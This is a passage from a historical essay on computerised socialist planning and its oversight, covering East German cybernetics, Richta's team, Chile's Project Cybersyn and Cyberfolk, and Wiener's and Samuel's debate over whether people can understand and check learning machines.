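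This is a neat argument against bureaucracy because it limits how many reports are worth collecting. But it assumes that the director already knows the fastest fluctuation and that the measurements are honest. A factory manager who knows the date of the next check can work his staff hard just before it. The results of Klaus and Schnauß's formula would then reflect what the manager wanted his superior to see.

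Heinz Liebscher, one of Klaus's pupils, took the idea further in a 1966 booklet with a print run of 20,000. He thought that in a fully cybernetic society, "regulating" would replace direction and control from above. Feedback would make the corrections, leaving the higher office little to do except set the goal. This was attractive to factory managers but awkward for party officials whose work consisted of giving instructions.

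Much of this was never put into practice. Segal reports that factory managers were never able to apply the theories, and that hundreds of young people trained in cybernetics through exchanges with the Soviet Union had no prospect of using their training. Ulbricht had a secret working group on the subject, which Klaus's former assistant Rainer Thiel later called a farce.

Cronrath (1971), in *On the Development of Socialist Democracy in the German Democratic Republic*, found that the reforms appeared to move some power from the political leadership to economic and technical managers. They also gave workers a little more say in their own plants, including in how the plants met their targets. He was hopeful about these changes, but he acknowledged that the public still had no control over general policy or central planning, which set those targets.

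The reaction came after the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement of 1968. In April 1969 the East German Central Committee attacked an article by Liebscher, and the editor who published it immediately lost his post. Kurt Hager, the party's chief ideologist, criticised Liebscher in the party newspaper. Segal thinks the leaders panicked because cybernetics might call the party's leadership into question. Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971 and, by Segal's account, told the party congress that cybernetics and systems research had finally proved to be pseudosciences.

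East German economists continued to hold conferences on cybernetics until 1985, and Klaus kept publishing, though now partly in a series criticising bourgeois ideology. The party evidently accepted feedback as a technique for managing production, but not the conclusion that the leadership needed correction from outside.

### Richta's case for participation

Researchers in Czechoslovakia reached that conclusion by studying economic growth. National income fell in 1963, which was embarrassing for a planned economy and made the party more willing to listen to new ideas. The philosopher Radovan Richta led a large team at the Academy of Sciences that included economists, sociologists, psychologists and engineers, and in 1966 they published *Civilization at the Crossroads*.

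The team argued that the old kind of industrial growth came from adding more workers, machines and steel. A central office could direct this growth fairly well, because each new steel mill needed much the same things as the last. Most workers tended machines and repeated the same movements, but automation would take over this work. Further growth would then depend on research, design and organisation, and therefore on how far people developed their abilities.

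Richta's team thought that management by command, which had helped to build heavy industry, would hold back an economy based on science, because officials cannot order engineers to have ideas as they can order a factory to make more steel. The team therefore wanted more spending on education, more free time and more room for initiative. They presented wide participation as necessary for efficiency as well as a humanist ideal, which made their argument hard for a party committed to economic progress to reject.

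The argument is weak because it may justify freedom only for people whose ideas the economy needs. A government could accept it in full and give laboratories more independence without giving cleaners or pensioners any new influence over the plan. The team saw that specialists might become a separate group and hoped that better education and more creative work would narrow the gap. Abendroth had placed the same hope in education, and the same objection applies here.

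In 1968 the reformers also began to give people some political rights. The party's Action Programme of April adopted the team's language about a scientific and technological revolution, and parliament abolished censorship in June. By January 1969 about 120 enterprises, with more than 800,000 employees, had elected workers' councils somewhat like Yugoslavia's. Soviet-led troops had by then occupied Czechoslovakia for five months. The new leadership restored censorship and got rid of the councils, so nobody could learn whether the councils would have demanded better data or a different national plan.

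Richta accepted the new leadership and became head of the Academy's institute for philosophy and sociology, where many reform-minded scholars lost their jobs. Officials across the Soviet bloc used his phrase about a scientific and technological revolution throughout the 1970s. They kept the forecast that science would transform production but dropped the argument that this required people to take part in decisions.

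### Two socialist criticisms and the party's answer

On 19 March 1970, half a year before the Politburo discussed Glushkov's project, Andrei Sakharov, Valentin Turchin and Roy Medvedev wrote to Brezhnev, Kosygin and Nikolai Podgorny, the head of state. Sakharov had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, Turchin was a physicist and computer scientist, and Medvedev was a Marxist historian. They wrote that the Soviet Union produced more coal than the United States but was far behind in chemistry and immeasurably behind in computing. They thought the gap in the economic use of computers was so wide that the two countries seemed to live in different eras.

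They blamed the undemocratic habits that had survived from Stalin's time, especially restrictions on information and independent thought, rather than socialism itself. They argued that a few people at the top could not solve the problems of running a modern economy, however much those leaders believed they knew. Millions of people at every level had to contribute, and to do so they needed to exchange information and ideas. In their letter, they proposed more public information about the state of the country, an institute to study public opinion, an end to the jamming of foreign radio, and a gradual move to elections with several candidates. They expected the party to lead these changes.

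Strict secrecy did less harm to the Soviet space programme, which put the first satellite and the first man into space, than to economic planning. A rocket programme has one goal, and its failures are obvious. An economic plan depends on truthful reports from thousands of factories about things that only the people there can see. American computing also had more money and competing manufacturers behind it, so the letter probably gave too much weight to political freedom in explaining the hardware gap. It was more convincing about the use of computers in management. The Soviet leaders made no public reply, and in 1980 they banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky.

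The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov had a different objection to planning machines. In *On Idols and Ideals* (1968), he mocked the belief that engineers would soon build a machine wiser than people. He saw thinking as something people do together as they live and work in a society, using language and culture inherited from earlier generations. In his view, a brain does not think on its own, so a copy of its circuits would not think either. People who deferred to such a machine would be worshipping their own collective abilities in the form of an object, as believers do with an idol.

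Ilyenkov also pointed out that a machine working by fixed rules treats a contradiction as a fault, while human thinking often begins with one. A program can weigh the tenants' need for fuel against the country's need for machines once someone has set the weights. Ilyenkov thought the real intellectual work was deciding what the conflict meant and how to change the situation that produced it. Machines may become better at this than he expected, but his warning about idols would still apply to officials who present their own choice of weights as a result of the computer's calculations.

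He was not a liberal. He wanted people to overcome the division between those who think and those who carry out orders, mainly through better education, which would teach children to deal with contradictions instead of memorising answers.

The party answered such critics that society already governed itself through the party. Its 1961 programme declared that the Soviet state had become a state of the whole people and that the party had become the people's vanguard. On this view, neither a data network nor a planning office needed separate public control. Malinovsky repeats Kitov's story of an official who rejected computer methods, saying that "the Party has its own methods" and that it asked the Soviet people for advice.

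The party received many letters and held many meetings, but it chose which advice to publish, and people had nowhere to dispute the national figures. This also hurt the leaders, because they relied on reports from officials who had strong reasons to please them.

In February 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship, Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published "The Cunning Figure" in the magazine *Novy Mir*. They calculated that Soviet national income had grown about sevenfold since 1928, whereas official statistics showed growth of more than eightyfold. Khanin had worked this out largely from figures the state had published, without a national computer network.

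## Project Cybersyn under Chile's elected government

From 1971 until the military coup of September 1973, Chile tried to manage a socialist economy with a computer network called Project Cybersyn. Unlike any Soviet-bloc country, Chile had contested elections, an opposition press and a parliament where the government lacked a majority. Cybersyn's computer was meant to warn officials when a state-owned factory was in trouble. It never drew up a national plan, but the project is still the period's main practical test of a planning computer under an elected socialist government.

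Allende won the presidency in 1970 with under 37 per cent of the vote, and Congress then confirmed him. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 of the most important industries. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in the first year were on its original list. The government replaced the firms' managers with its own appointees, called interventors, and divided the posts among the coalition parties with little regard to competence. Some workers refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party.

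In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer for help. Beer was a British consultant who applied cybernetics to running companies. He arrived that November and eventually made eleven visits of about two weeks each, for $500 a day. The standard account of what followed is the historian Eden Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), which draws on project papers and interviews with the people who built the system.

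### Units within units

Beer started from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances to deal with. Suppose CORFO watches 100 plants with five indicators each, and every indicator is either normal or abnormal. Together, the plants can then be in 2⁵⁰⁰ states, a number with 151 digits. No office in Santiago could prepare a response to each. Beer concluded that the plants should deal with nearly everything themselves and pass only the exceptions upwards.

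He took the pattern from the human nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without any conscious decision. His "viable system model" has five levels, and each unit at the bottom is supposed to contain the same five levels again. Medina gives the intended arrangement both for a single state enterprise and for CORFO as a whole:

| Level | Task | In one enterprise | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
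| 1 | Do the work | Individual plants | Committees for textiles, steel, forestry and so on |
| 2 | Carry and compare information | Information unit | Telex network and data processing |
| 3 | Run daily operations | Operations manager | General administration |
| 4 | Look ahead | Deputy manager for development | Planning staff, with the simulator and operations room |
| 5 | Set the overall direction | Interventor and board | Executive vice-president |

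Herman Schwember, a member of the Chilean team, later drew twelve such units nested inside one another, from a single worker through the work team, the workshop and the enterprise to the nation.

Hardly any Chilean state enterprise had a level 4, so adopting the model meant creating a new layer of management. The biological comparison also leaves out conflicts of interest. Unlike a hand, which has no interests apart from the body's, the workers of a textile mill may well object if the government sends their cotton elsewhere. Beer accepted that one division's needs might have to give way to another's, and he thought only the top level could settle such conflicts. His units governed themselves only in ordinary times, and those above them set the terms.

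### One factory's daily figure

Engineers from CORFO and a state technology institute connected a plant by visiting it, drawing a flow chart of its production and choosing about five indicators, such as energy use, raw materials or attendance. The share of employees absent on a given day counted as a measure of "social unease".

An imaginary cotton mill has 400 employees, of whom 20 are usually absent. One Monday 60 are absent, so the absence rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. The mill sends this figure by telex to Santiago, where operators enter it into the computer. The program discards figures within the normal range, but this one is outside it, so the program has to classify the change as a one-day accident, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.

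The program did this with Bayesian forecasting, which revises probabilities as new data comes in. In a much simplified version with invented numbers, suppose past records suggest that such a jump is a one-day accident 90 per cent of the time and lasting 10 per cent of the time. On Tuesday the mill reports 15 per cent again. The chance of that is 2 per cent if Monday was an accident, and 80 per cent if the change is lasting. The new probability of a lasting change is

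(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.82

Two days' figures have raised it from 10 to 82 per cent, long before a monthly report would have mentioned the mill at all.

Beer called the resulting alarm an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In his design, only the mill's interventor would receive it at first, and he could respond however he thought sensible. If the figure had not recovered after a fixed time, the alarm would pass to the textile committee, then to CORFO's general management. If the problem still persisted, senior officials would meet in the operations room, and as a last resort the head of CORFO would decide.

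The engineers set a recovery time for each plant, which was how long it had to fix a problem before the committee above it was told. Beer called choosing this period "designing freedom". It looked like a technical setting, but it was the most political number in the system. If a weaving mill has yarn for four days and the spinning mill that supplies it has six days to recover, the looms stop before the textile committee hears about the trouble. Cutting the period to two days keeps the looms running but takes away most of the spinning mill's time to solve the problem alone. Beer thought there was a best value that gave each plant as much autonomy as the whole system could bear. But that value depends on how much lost cloth to accept for each extra day of independence, which the engineers could not find in the production data.

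Daily practice was much simpler. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the firms' figures every afternoon, processed them and sent the results straight to CORFO's control room. Nobody notified the interventors or passed the alarm up level by level. The central office therefore learned of problems first, and the factory, which was supposed to have a head start, might not be told at all.

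### What the team built

Cybersyn consisted of a telex network (Cybernet), statistical programs (Cyberstride), an economic simulator (CHECO) and an operations room. Computers were scarce. Chile had fewer than fifty in 1968, and the state computing company, which owned four large ones, could spare time on only one, an IBM. When results from that machine began to take more than 48 hours, the project moved to a less busy Burroughs machine. Telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, were easier to get. *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from Medina's 2011 book, reports that the national telecommunications company had 400 in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed.

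| Part | What the team planned | What existed by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | A link to every nationalised firm | In regular use by the government |
| Statistical programs | Daily filtering and alarms for every plant | First results in March 1972; over 100 firms included by May 1973, or 26.7 per cent of the nationalised total |
| Economic simulator | A place to try out policies before adopting them | Experimental versions only |
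| Operations room | A decision centre for CORFO, with simpler rooms in the factories | One prototype, which never went into operation |

The 26.7 per cent figure counts firms that the system included. It does not measure how many alarms they produced or whether anyone acted on them. The programs that printed the first results on 21 March 1972 were temporary. A British team at the consultancy Arthur Andersen had written them in London while the Chileans worked on a permanent set. Beer was still delighted and telexed a colleague that they had done the impossible, which was only a slight exaggeration given that they had one shared computer and four months.

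The simulator was the part of Cybersyn closest to the planning computers that Frisch and Lange had in mind, since ministers could have used it to compare policies. Ron Anderton built most of it in England, with a programming tool from Jay Forrester's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Chilean team under the chemical engineer Mario Grandi checked his calculations. They tested the model on national statistics, and the results were disappointing. Beer's group blamed the age of the statistics and concluded that they needed newer data. They may have been right, but nobody could tell from such old statistics whether the model was also bad.

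The operations room became the project's emblem, and photographs of it have probably done more for Cybersyn's reputation than its use did. The room had seven chairs in a circle, surrounded by screens, with large buttons instead of a keyboard. Delays in finding a building and in deliveries from Britain held up the prototype until the end of December 1972.

### The strike of October 1972

Truck owners, joined by shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations, stopped work in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt. An association with 40,000 members led the stoppage, and the government could count on about 200 trucks in a country some 5,000 kilometres long.

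Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO, with 20 telex machines in one room. The government extended the network beyond industry and used it to find out which roads were open, where its trucks were, and which towns were running out of fuel or food. Beer said the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network made it possible to coordinate the 200 trucks. The government survived, and Allende soon made Flores minister of economics.

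Medina concludes that the telex network was vital. It very likely helped, since a government that knows which road is blocked can send its few trucks down another. But the witnesses (Flores, Beer and Silva) all worked for the government or the project, and Flores was promoted partly because of the network's reported success. Nobody has compared deliveries to towns with and without a telex link. The strike also ended after Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet, which may have mattered more than the network. Thousands of workers also kept factories running and moved goods themselves.

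A second truck strike, in August 1973, showed the network's limits more clearly. The government again used the same network to find trucks and open roads. This time the opposition attacked the trucks, buses and trains that were still running, and by the middle of the month 20 people were dead. Drivers risked being shot at, so information about open roads was of little use to them.

Neither strike tested the planning computer. People sent each other messages, mostly as text, and the statistical programs had no important part in the response. After the first strike, CORFO began combining reports from the whole country into a daily summary with charts of production, transport and bottlenecks, which a messenger took to the presidential palace. Its data was a few days old, whereas the earlier statistics had been about six months late. The summary may be Cybersyn's most solid achievement, because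 the reports survive and the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's memory of a crisis.

After the October 1972 strike, Flores came to think that no system like Cybersyn could do much about inflation, the lack of foreign credit, hoarding or the threat of a coup, while Beer thought cybernetics should now spread from production to distribution, consumption and government itself. Flores understood Chile's immediate position better. The United States was cutting off credit and funding opposition parties and newspapers, and the five indicators for each factory did not measure those pressures.

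### Who was in control

Beer said that Allende had settled this question in one remark. Beer was sketching the five levels for him and was about to explain that level 5 was the president when Allende said, "At last, the people." Only Beer told this story, however, and the diagram for CORFO shows the agency's executive vice-president at level 5.

Flores ran the political side of the project and Beer the scientific side. Flores chose the first team largely from his friends and paid for the work with CORFO's resources. He recalled that he did not have to convince anyone, because the sums were tiny by CORFO's standards. An elected president had appointed the people in charge and supported them to the end, so Cybersyn had an electoral basis. But it needed no separate approval from Congress, and Beer's design gave Congress no role.

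Congress fought the government over which factories the state could own, rather than over Cybersyn. In 1971 the Christian Democrats proposed an amendment that would have required a new law for every expropriation. Allende disputed its legality, and the conflict continued until August 1973, when the Chamber of Deputies accused the government of breaking the constitution. During this dispute, CORFO's engineers decided what to measure in the factories.

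Beer wanted workers to have much more control than this. He recommended that they build the models of their own plants, arguing that nobody knew a plant better than "the man whose life is spent working in it". He planned training courses for workers' committees and a simpler operations room for each factory, with blackboards instead of screens. In a lecture in February 1973 he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power".

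The evidence from the factories does not support him. The engineers had explicit instructions to work with the workers' committees, but according to Medina they often talked down to the workers, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. Some played down the project's politics to avoid disputes. The coup interrupted the training courses before they had any visible effect, and most workers never learned that the system existed. The engineer who modelled the textile plants wrote to Beer in 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He feared the result would be more bureaucracy.

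There was at least one exception. At Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, workers used the production indicators to argue for bonuses, and seeing the figures encouraged them to think about collective output. This account comes from the company's interventor, or state-appointed manager, who had also directed the state computing company and was hardly neutral. But he admitted that Mademsa dropped all work on Cybersyn when he left, which an enthusiast would have little reason to invent.

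Obradović had found in Yugoslavia that managers and experts dominated meetings even though workers had a legal right to decide. Chilean workers had no comparable right over the models, so the outcome is not surprising, and a few months of training would hardly have changed it. Even Schwember, who put the worker at the centre of his diagrams, later wrote that workers should learn to accept expert advice and sometimes to demand it. Beer disagreed so strongly that he wrote to Allende urging that workers learn to build the models themselves.

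Beer assumed that the men in the operations room could not type, so he used large buttons to remove the need for "the girl" between them and the machinery. He also thought the buttons would suit workers' committees one day. Medina points out that the design reflected assumptions that power would stay with men and that "workers" meant people in factories, not typists.

The complete design would also have given workers only limited freedom. They could have chosen how to bring a figure back to normal, but Allende told the French writer Régis Debray that his government favoured a centralised economy in which enterprises would follow its production plans. In Castoriadis's plan factory, by contrast, the workers would have voted on the targets. In practice, Cybersyn at most let Chilean workers help describe their plant.

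### The attacks of 1973

Cybersyn became widely known in January 1973, when the London *Observer* ran the headline "Chile run by computer". The Chilean weekly *Ercilla* published an article about Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* told readers that the government was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and the radical magazine *Science for People* criticised the system as too centralised and dangerous to the Chilean people.

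In a letter to *New Scientist*, Herb Grosch, a well-known computer specialist at the American National Bureau of Standards, said he did not believe that Beer's team could have got a new model of this size working within a few months on unfamiliar and primitive equipment. He also found the whole concept monstrous and thought Chile was lucky that it was still only a bad dream. Grosch had advised the previous Chilean government on computing and knew the equipment. He was right that the complete system did not exist, though a good part of the telex network did.

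The magazines exaggerated what one shared computer and a few indicators per plant could do. The system recorded absence rates for factories and did not track individuals. Still, a government that learns every day where "social unease" is rising can send a mediator or the police, and the software did not restrict that choice.

Beer replied that he was building the people's tools in consultation with Chilean workers, and that his design protected each plant's autonomy by keeping routine information away from the centre. The design does support the argument about autonomy, because an office that receives only exceptions cannot easily meddle in everything. But Benadof's account of the afternoon routine and the evidence about the engineers' visits undermine that argument. Beer intended to consult workers, but little consultation took place.

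Beer came close to conceding the critics' main point. In April 1973 he wrote a report on "decybernation", his term for the government taking his inventions apart and using the pieces to serve its old ways of working. He warned that tools used like that could become "instruments of oppression". Some people already wanted the pieces. Members of Chilean opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, minus the workers' participation. General Carlos Prats, the head of the army, was interested in military uses of the operations room. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems for them, which suggests that the technology did not itself protect freedom.

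On 8 September 1973 Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. The coup came three days later, before the move. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) says soldiers found the room in the palace, which conflicts with Medina's account. The article also describes Cybersyn's purpose as letting "powerful men" make decisions with information from the factory floor, which is unfair to Beer's aims but fairly close to how the system worked. The soldiers did not need Cybersyn's data, such as factory absence rates, to arrest union leaders. The new dictatorship did not keep the system going, so nobody found out how useful it would have been for repression.

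Medina admires what the team achieved with so little, but concludes that technocracy generally prevailed over ideology in the factories, and that the new tools strengthened management practices that had kept workers powerless before Allende. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, thinks only the telex network proved useful, and in a way nobody had intended. Both judgements seem right on the evidence, but the project had less than two years, so they do not settle whether Beer's full design would have changed the factories over ten years.

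### Cyberfolk and the electronic public

In 1972 Beer also proposed Project Cyberfolk, which would have put "algedonic meters" in a representative sample of Chilean homes. According to the writer Evgeny Morozov, in a passage in P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, each meter had a pointer that its owner could turn anywhere between extreme unhappiness and complete bliss. The television network would carry the signals back and combine them into a single reading, so that a minister announcing a policy on television could see the country's reaction during the speech.

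Elections give a government feedback only every few years, and a letter to a ministry may never reach anyone who can act on it. The meter would have given feedback continuously, and people who could not read could have used it. Unlike an opinion poll, it had no questions that someone could slant. Beer hoped that a government that saw the public's displeasure at once would respond to it instead of suppressing it.

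The meters never got beyond a few prototypes. Beer did not work out in detail how the signals would travel, and no Chilean audience used them during a real broadcast. Some of his colleagues thought the larger plans were politically unrealistic.

Even a perfect network would have lost most of the information by averaging the answers into a single reading. Suppose the minister announces plan A from the fuel and machines economy. Tenants in half the homes are delighted and turn their pointers to 10, while machine builders in the other half are furious and turn theirs to 0. The reading is 5. It would also be 5 if everybody were indifferent, so the minister could not tell that the country was divided. In 1948 Dubarle had feared a government that looked after "statistical happiness", which is what the average reading would have measured. Showing how the answers were spread would reveal the division,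 but the minister would still not know whether people disliked the plan, one sentence in the speech or the minister.

Two other schemes of the same years tried to bring debate into the process. The West German systems researcher Helmut Krauch developed ORAKEL, which the broadcaster WDR televised in the early 1970s. Experts and spokespeople for rival interests debated a public issue in the studio. Viewers telephoned in their judgements during the programme, a computer added them up, and the debaters had to take the totals into account as they continued. Krauch argued for the general approach in his book *Computer-Demokratie* (1972).

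Amitai Etzioni, an American sociologist, published the design for MINERVA in the same year and called it an "electronic town hall". Citizens would talk in small groups by conference call, and each group would send a representative to the next round. Radio and cable television would carry the wider debate. Etzioni and his colleagues tested the telephone part with members of the League of Women Voters in New Jersey.

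| | What people could send | Who opened the subject | How far the trials went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberfolk | Pleasure or displeasure | The politician on television | A few prototype meters |
| ORAKEL | Judgements on points in a debate | The programme's makers | Television broadcasts with viewers taking part |
| MINERVA | Arguments, through group representatives | The organisers, and partly the groups | Conference calls in one civic organisation |

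ORAKEL got further with the general public than Cyberfolk did, since viewers influenced a real discussion. But many West German homes had no telephone, people with strong opinions are more likely to call, and no government had promised to act on the totals. Participants in the MINERVA trial were unusually willing league members who were used to discussing policy, so their calls are weak evidence of how people who avoid meetings would behave.

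Etzioni's design comes closest to answering the objection that an instant reaction is not deliberation. A viewer who turns a pointer cannot hear why a neighbour turned it the other way. Many of the answers Converse collected changed between interviews, and a meter would have recorded each change as if it were a demand. In Etzioni's conference calls, people at least have to explain themselves, but the process takes longer and loses some accuracy. If every group has ten members and sends one to the next round, 10,000 people need four rounds to choose a single spokesperson. If four people in every group of ten oppose a plan and the majority always picks the speaker, no opponent reaches the second round, even though opponents make up 40 per cent of the public.

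All three schemes are open to the other objection, that whoever asks the question has power over the answer. Cyberfolk works without a question, but the minister picks the announcement and may choose a popular one for the evening when the meters are on. In Krauch's scheme, a television producer picks the topic and the guests. MINERVA is better because the groups can raise their own subjects, but somebody still has to decide which of a thousand groups' subjects go on to the next round. Present-day AI tools for public deliberation can summarise far more comments than Krauch's switchboard could handle, but the people who run them still write the first question.

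## Whether overseers can understand the machine

Parliaments, workers' assemblies and ministers may have the right to reject a computer's plan but be unable to tell whether it is good. More time would have helped the French deputies of 1964, and better information would have helped the Chilean workers, but Norbert Wiener thought that even time and information might not be enough if the machine could learn.

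### Wiener's learning machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), Wiener used the example of a draughts program that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written in the 1950s. The program scored each possible move on a few features, multiplied each score by a weight, and made the move with the highest total. It also kept a record of past games and changed the weights to favour positions that had led to wins.

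Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), gives 9, 4, 4 and 10, 3, 2 as possible weights for control of the board, mobility and number of pieces. With invented scores for two moves, the change of weights is enough to change the program's choice:

| | Control | Mobility | Pieces | Total with 9, 4, 4 | Total with 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 39 | 37 |
| Move B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 42 | 35 |

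Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights, but he did not choose the new weights and could easily have failed to predict the switch from B to A. After about a day of practice, the program beat him fairly consistently. He was not an expert, though, and with more practice he could win again.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but this could be long after it had finished its work. He compared an overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because his nerves do not tell him where his legs are. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to an overseer who does not know when to press it.

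Wiener also worried that people would give machines the wrong goals. If the owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, he may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wanted people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

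Overseers have more time to correct a national plan than a missile system. The computer may finish in a minute, but a steel mill takes years to build, and parliament can reconsider in the meantime. The bottle factory is still a good warning, because its owner gets into trouble by learning too late, and overseers can likewise see an unneeded steel mill as progress until it opens.

Some officials might also prefer not to understand the machine. Wiener wrote that they could escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device with a "presumed objectivity". He compared this to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks.

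### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

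Wiener had partly invited this reply by bringing up the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines would take control of mankind. But Wiener's main argument did not depend on machines having a will, since the bottle factory in his example follows its instructions perfectly. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which never appeared. In it he predicted that machines would do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

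Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's argument. If a planning program has to raise national output as fast as possible, heating flats less in order to build more machines may be a subsidiary intention that the programmer discovers only on reading the plan. Samuel did establish that people remain responsible for the plan, so a minister cannot blame the computer for it. Wiener agreed, but being responsible for a plan does not help the minister foresee its effects.

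Samuel also told *Fortune* magazine that his program won through memory, accuracy and speed (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). He said that in a few seconds it did a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This was meant to be reassuring, but an overseer would not have years to check the analysis.

Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, and expected people's control over such a machine to grow with their understanding of thinking. This expectation assumes that nobody can build the machine before understanding how it works. But Burck describes the Perceptron, a device that got better at recognising letters by automatically strengthening connections that had led to successes, so its builder, Frank Rosenblatt,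 did not have to decide what each connection should do.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had seen little harm in computers, partly because Wiener thought they would always be far simpler than the brain. Samuel added that Wiener had failed to foresee their main use, storing and processing information. These are fair criticisms of Wiener's forecasting, but if computers turned out to be more capable than he expected, overseers had more to understand.

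### Checking a plan without following the calculation

Wiener suggested a way for people to test a machine they could not follow. In his 1964 book, he described one machine translating a text from English into Danish and a second, independent machine translating the result back. Someone who knows no Danish could then compare the two English versions. Wiener presented this test as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. He also wanted a translating machine to offer several versions of a sentence for a human expert to choose from, much as Paul Medow wanted planners to offer several plans.

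Linear programming has a better test, which uses shadow prices. In the economy of fuel and machines, the party that gave fuel a weight of 2 and machines a weight of 3 got a plan with 30 units of fuel and 60 of machines, which scores 240 points. The shadow prices were 0.4 points for an hour of labour and 1.3 for a unit of machine capacity. One unit of each product for final use therefore takes resources worth:

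fuel: 2.83 × 0.4 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 2 points

machines: 3.17 × 0.4 + 1.33 × 1.3 = 3 points

These equal the party's weights, so no plan can score more points than the resources it uses are worth. The country has 275 hours of labour and 100 units of machine capacity, worth 275 × 0.4 + 100 × 1.3 = 240 points. The computer's plan scores 240, so no feasible plan can score higher.

A member of parliament could check this with a pencil, without knowing how the computer found the plan. For thousands of products she would need a second computer, but its program could be much simpler than the one that drew up the plan. This answers much of the objection that overseers cannot follow the machine. But the test assumes that the coefficients and weights are correct, so if the fuel directors report 0.5 units of machines instead of 0.4, the wrong plan will still pass.

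Wiener thought this was where economists were weakest. He argued that steel production figures change their meaning with every new technique and competing material. The first aluminium skyscraper, for example, would alter the whole future demand for structural steel. He compared the economy to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules, and called precise formulas for such vague quantities "a sham and a waste of time". Ragnar Frisch's use of guessed data supports Wiener's criticism, but Wiener went too far, since Norwegian ministries got useful results from MODIS, a more modest model.

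### Fromm's fear and his institutions

In *The Revolution of Hope* (1968), Erich Fromm worried less that leaders would be unable to understand a computer than that they would not want to. According to Gusewelle's (1968) review in the *Kansas City Times*, Fromm thought that passivity, more than malice, allowed reasonable people to calculate how many deaths would be "acceptable" in a nuclear war. He argued that people who had once found certainty in religion now looked for it in computers, so a leader could start such a war with a clear conscience because he had acted on the best available advice.

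David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had given a more ordinary example in *Science*. A computer may plot a new road from physical data alone, leaving out how ugly the road will be, and officials who receive its neat answer are tempted to skip the value judgement. Burck replied that they were arguing from supposition, and that a company that left its decisions to a computer would lose business to smarter competitors. His point about competition is reasonable for companies, but it does not apply to a national planning office, which has no competitors.

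Random musings' *Erich Fromm on the Quest for AI (1968)* reprints a passage in which Fromm also asked why the idea of a computer exactly like a human being had become so popular. He suspected that it often expressed a flight from life into "the mechanical and purely cerebral". This may be true of some enthusiasts, but a minister may trust a forecast simply because the last three were right, and Fromm's explanation does not show that a computer's advice is bad.

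Mathilde Niel had raised a related problem in "The Phenomenon of Technology: Liberation or Alienation of Man?", an essay in Fromm's 1965 collection. She thought technology could free people from toil and want, but alienated them when they treated it as an end in itself. If so, understanding the computer is not enough, since overseers may follow every step of a plan and still accept its goal only because output is easy to calculate.

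Fromm wanted planners to aim at the best development of human beings rather than the largest output. In the economy of fuel and machines, they would have to count dull work, long hours and cold flats as well as units of each product. They would still need to decide how much an hour of dull work matters compared with a warm flat, and Fromm had no procedure for that. He proposed several institutions instead:

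| Proposal | What it would do | Power over a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Small face-to-face groups | Discuss public questions and live by humanist values | Persuasion |
| Participation at work | Give workers a share in decisions at every level of industry | Could change how an enterprise carries out a plan |
| Organised consumers | Refuse products they do not want | Could make the firm lose money |
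| Guaranteed income | Let people turn down work without going hungry | Planners could no longer count on people taking any job |
| National council of respected citizens | Study policies and publish its judgement | Publicity |

Fromm's council would have had about fifty members, chosen for their integrity and ability. Kirkus Reviews (1968) describes it as the head of a peaceful movement to influence foreign and internal affairs. It would have had no legal authority, so planners could have ignored its statements. Workers and consumers would have had more power, but mostly after the plan had reached the factory or the shop. Fromm gave none of these groups a computer or the right to demand another calculation.

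Fromm did have a stronger means of control in mind. In his preface to the Spanish edition, *Prefacio Español of "The Revolution of Hope"*, Fromm (1970) recalls writing the book somewhat hastily during Senator Eugene McCarthy's campaign for the presidential nomination. He was active in the campaign and hoped that a McCarthy presidency would change American policy. A president could have given planners orders, but McCarthy lost the nomination and Richard Nixon won the election, which left Fromm's movement with only persuasion.

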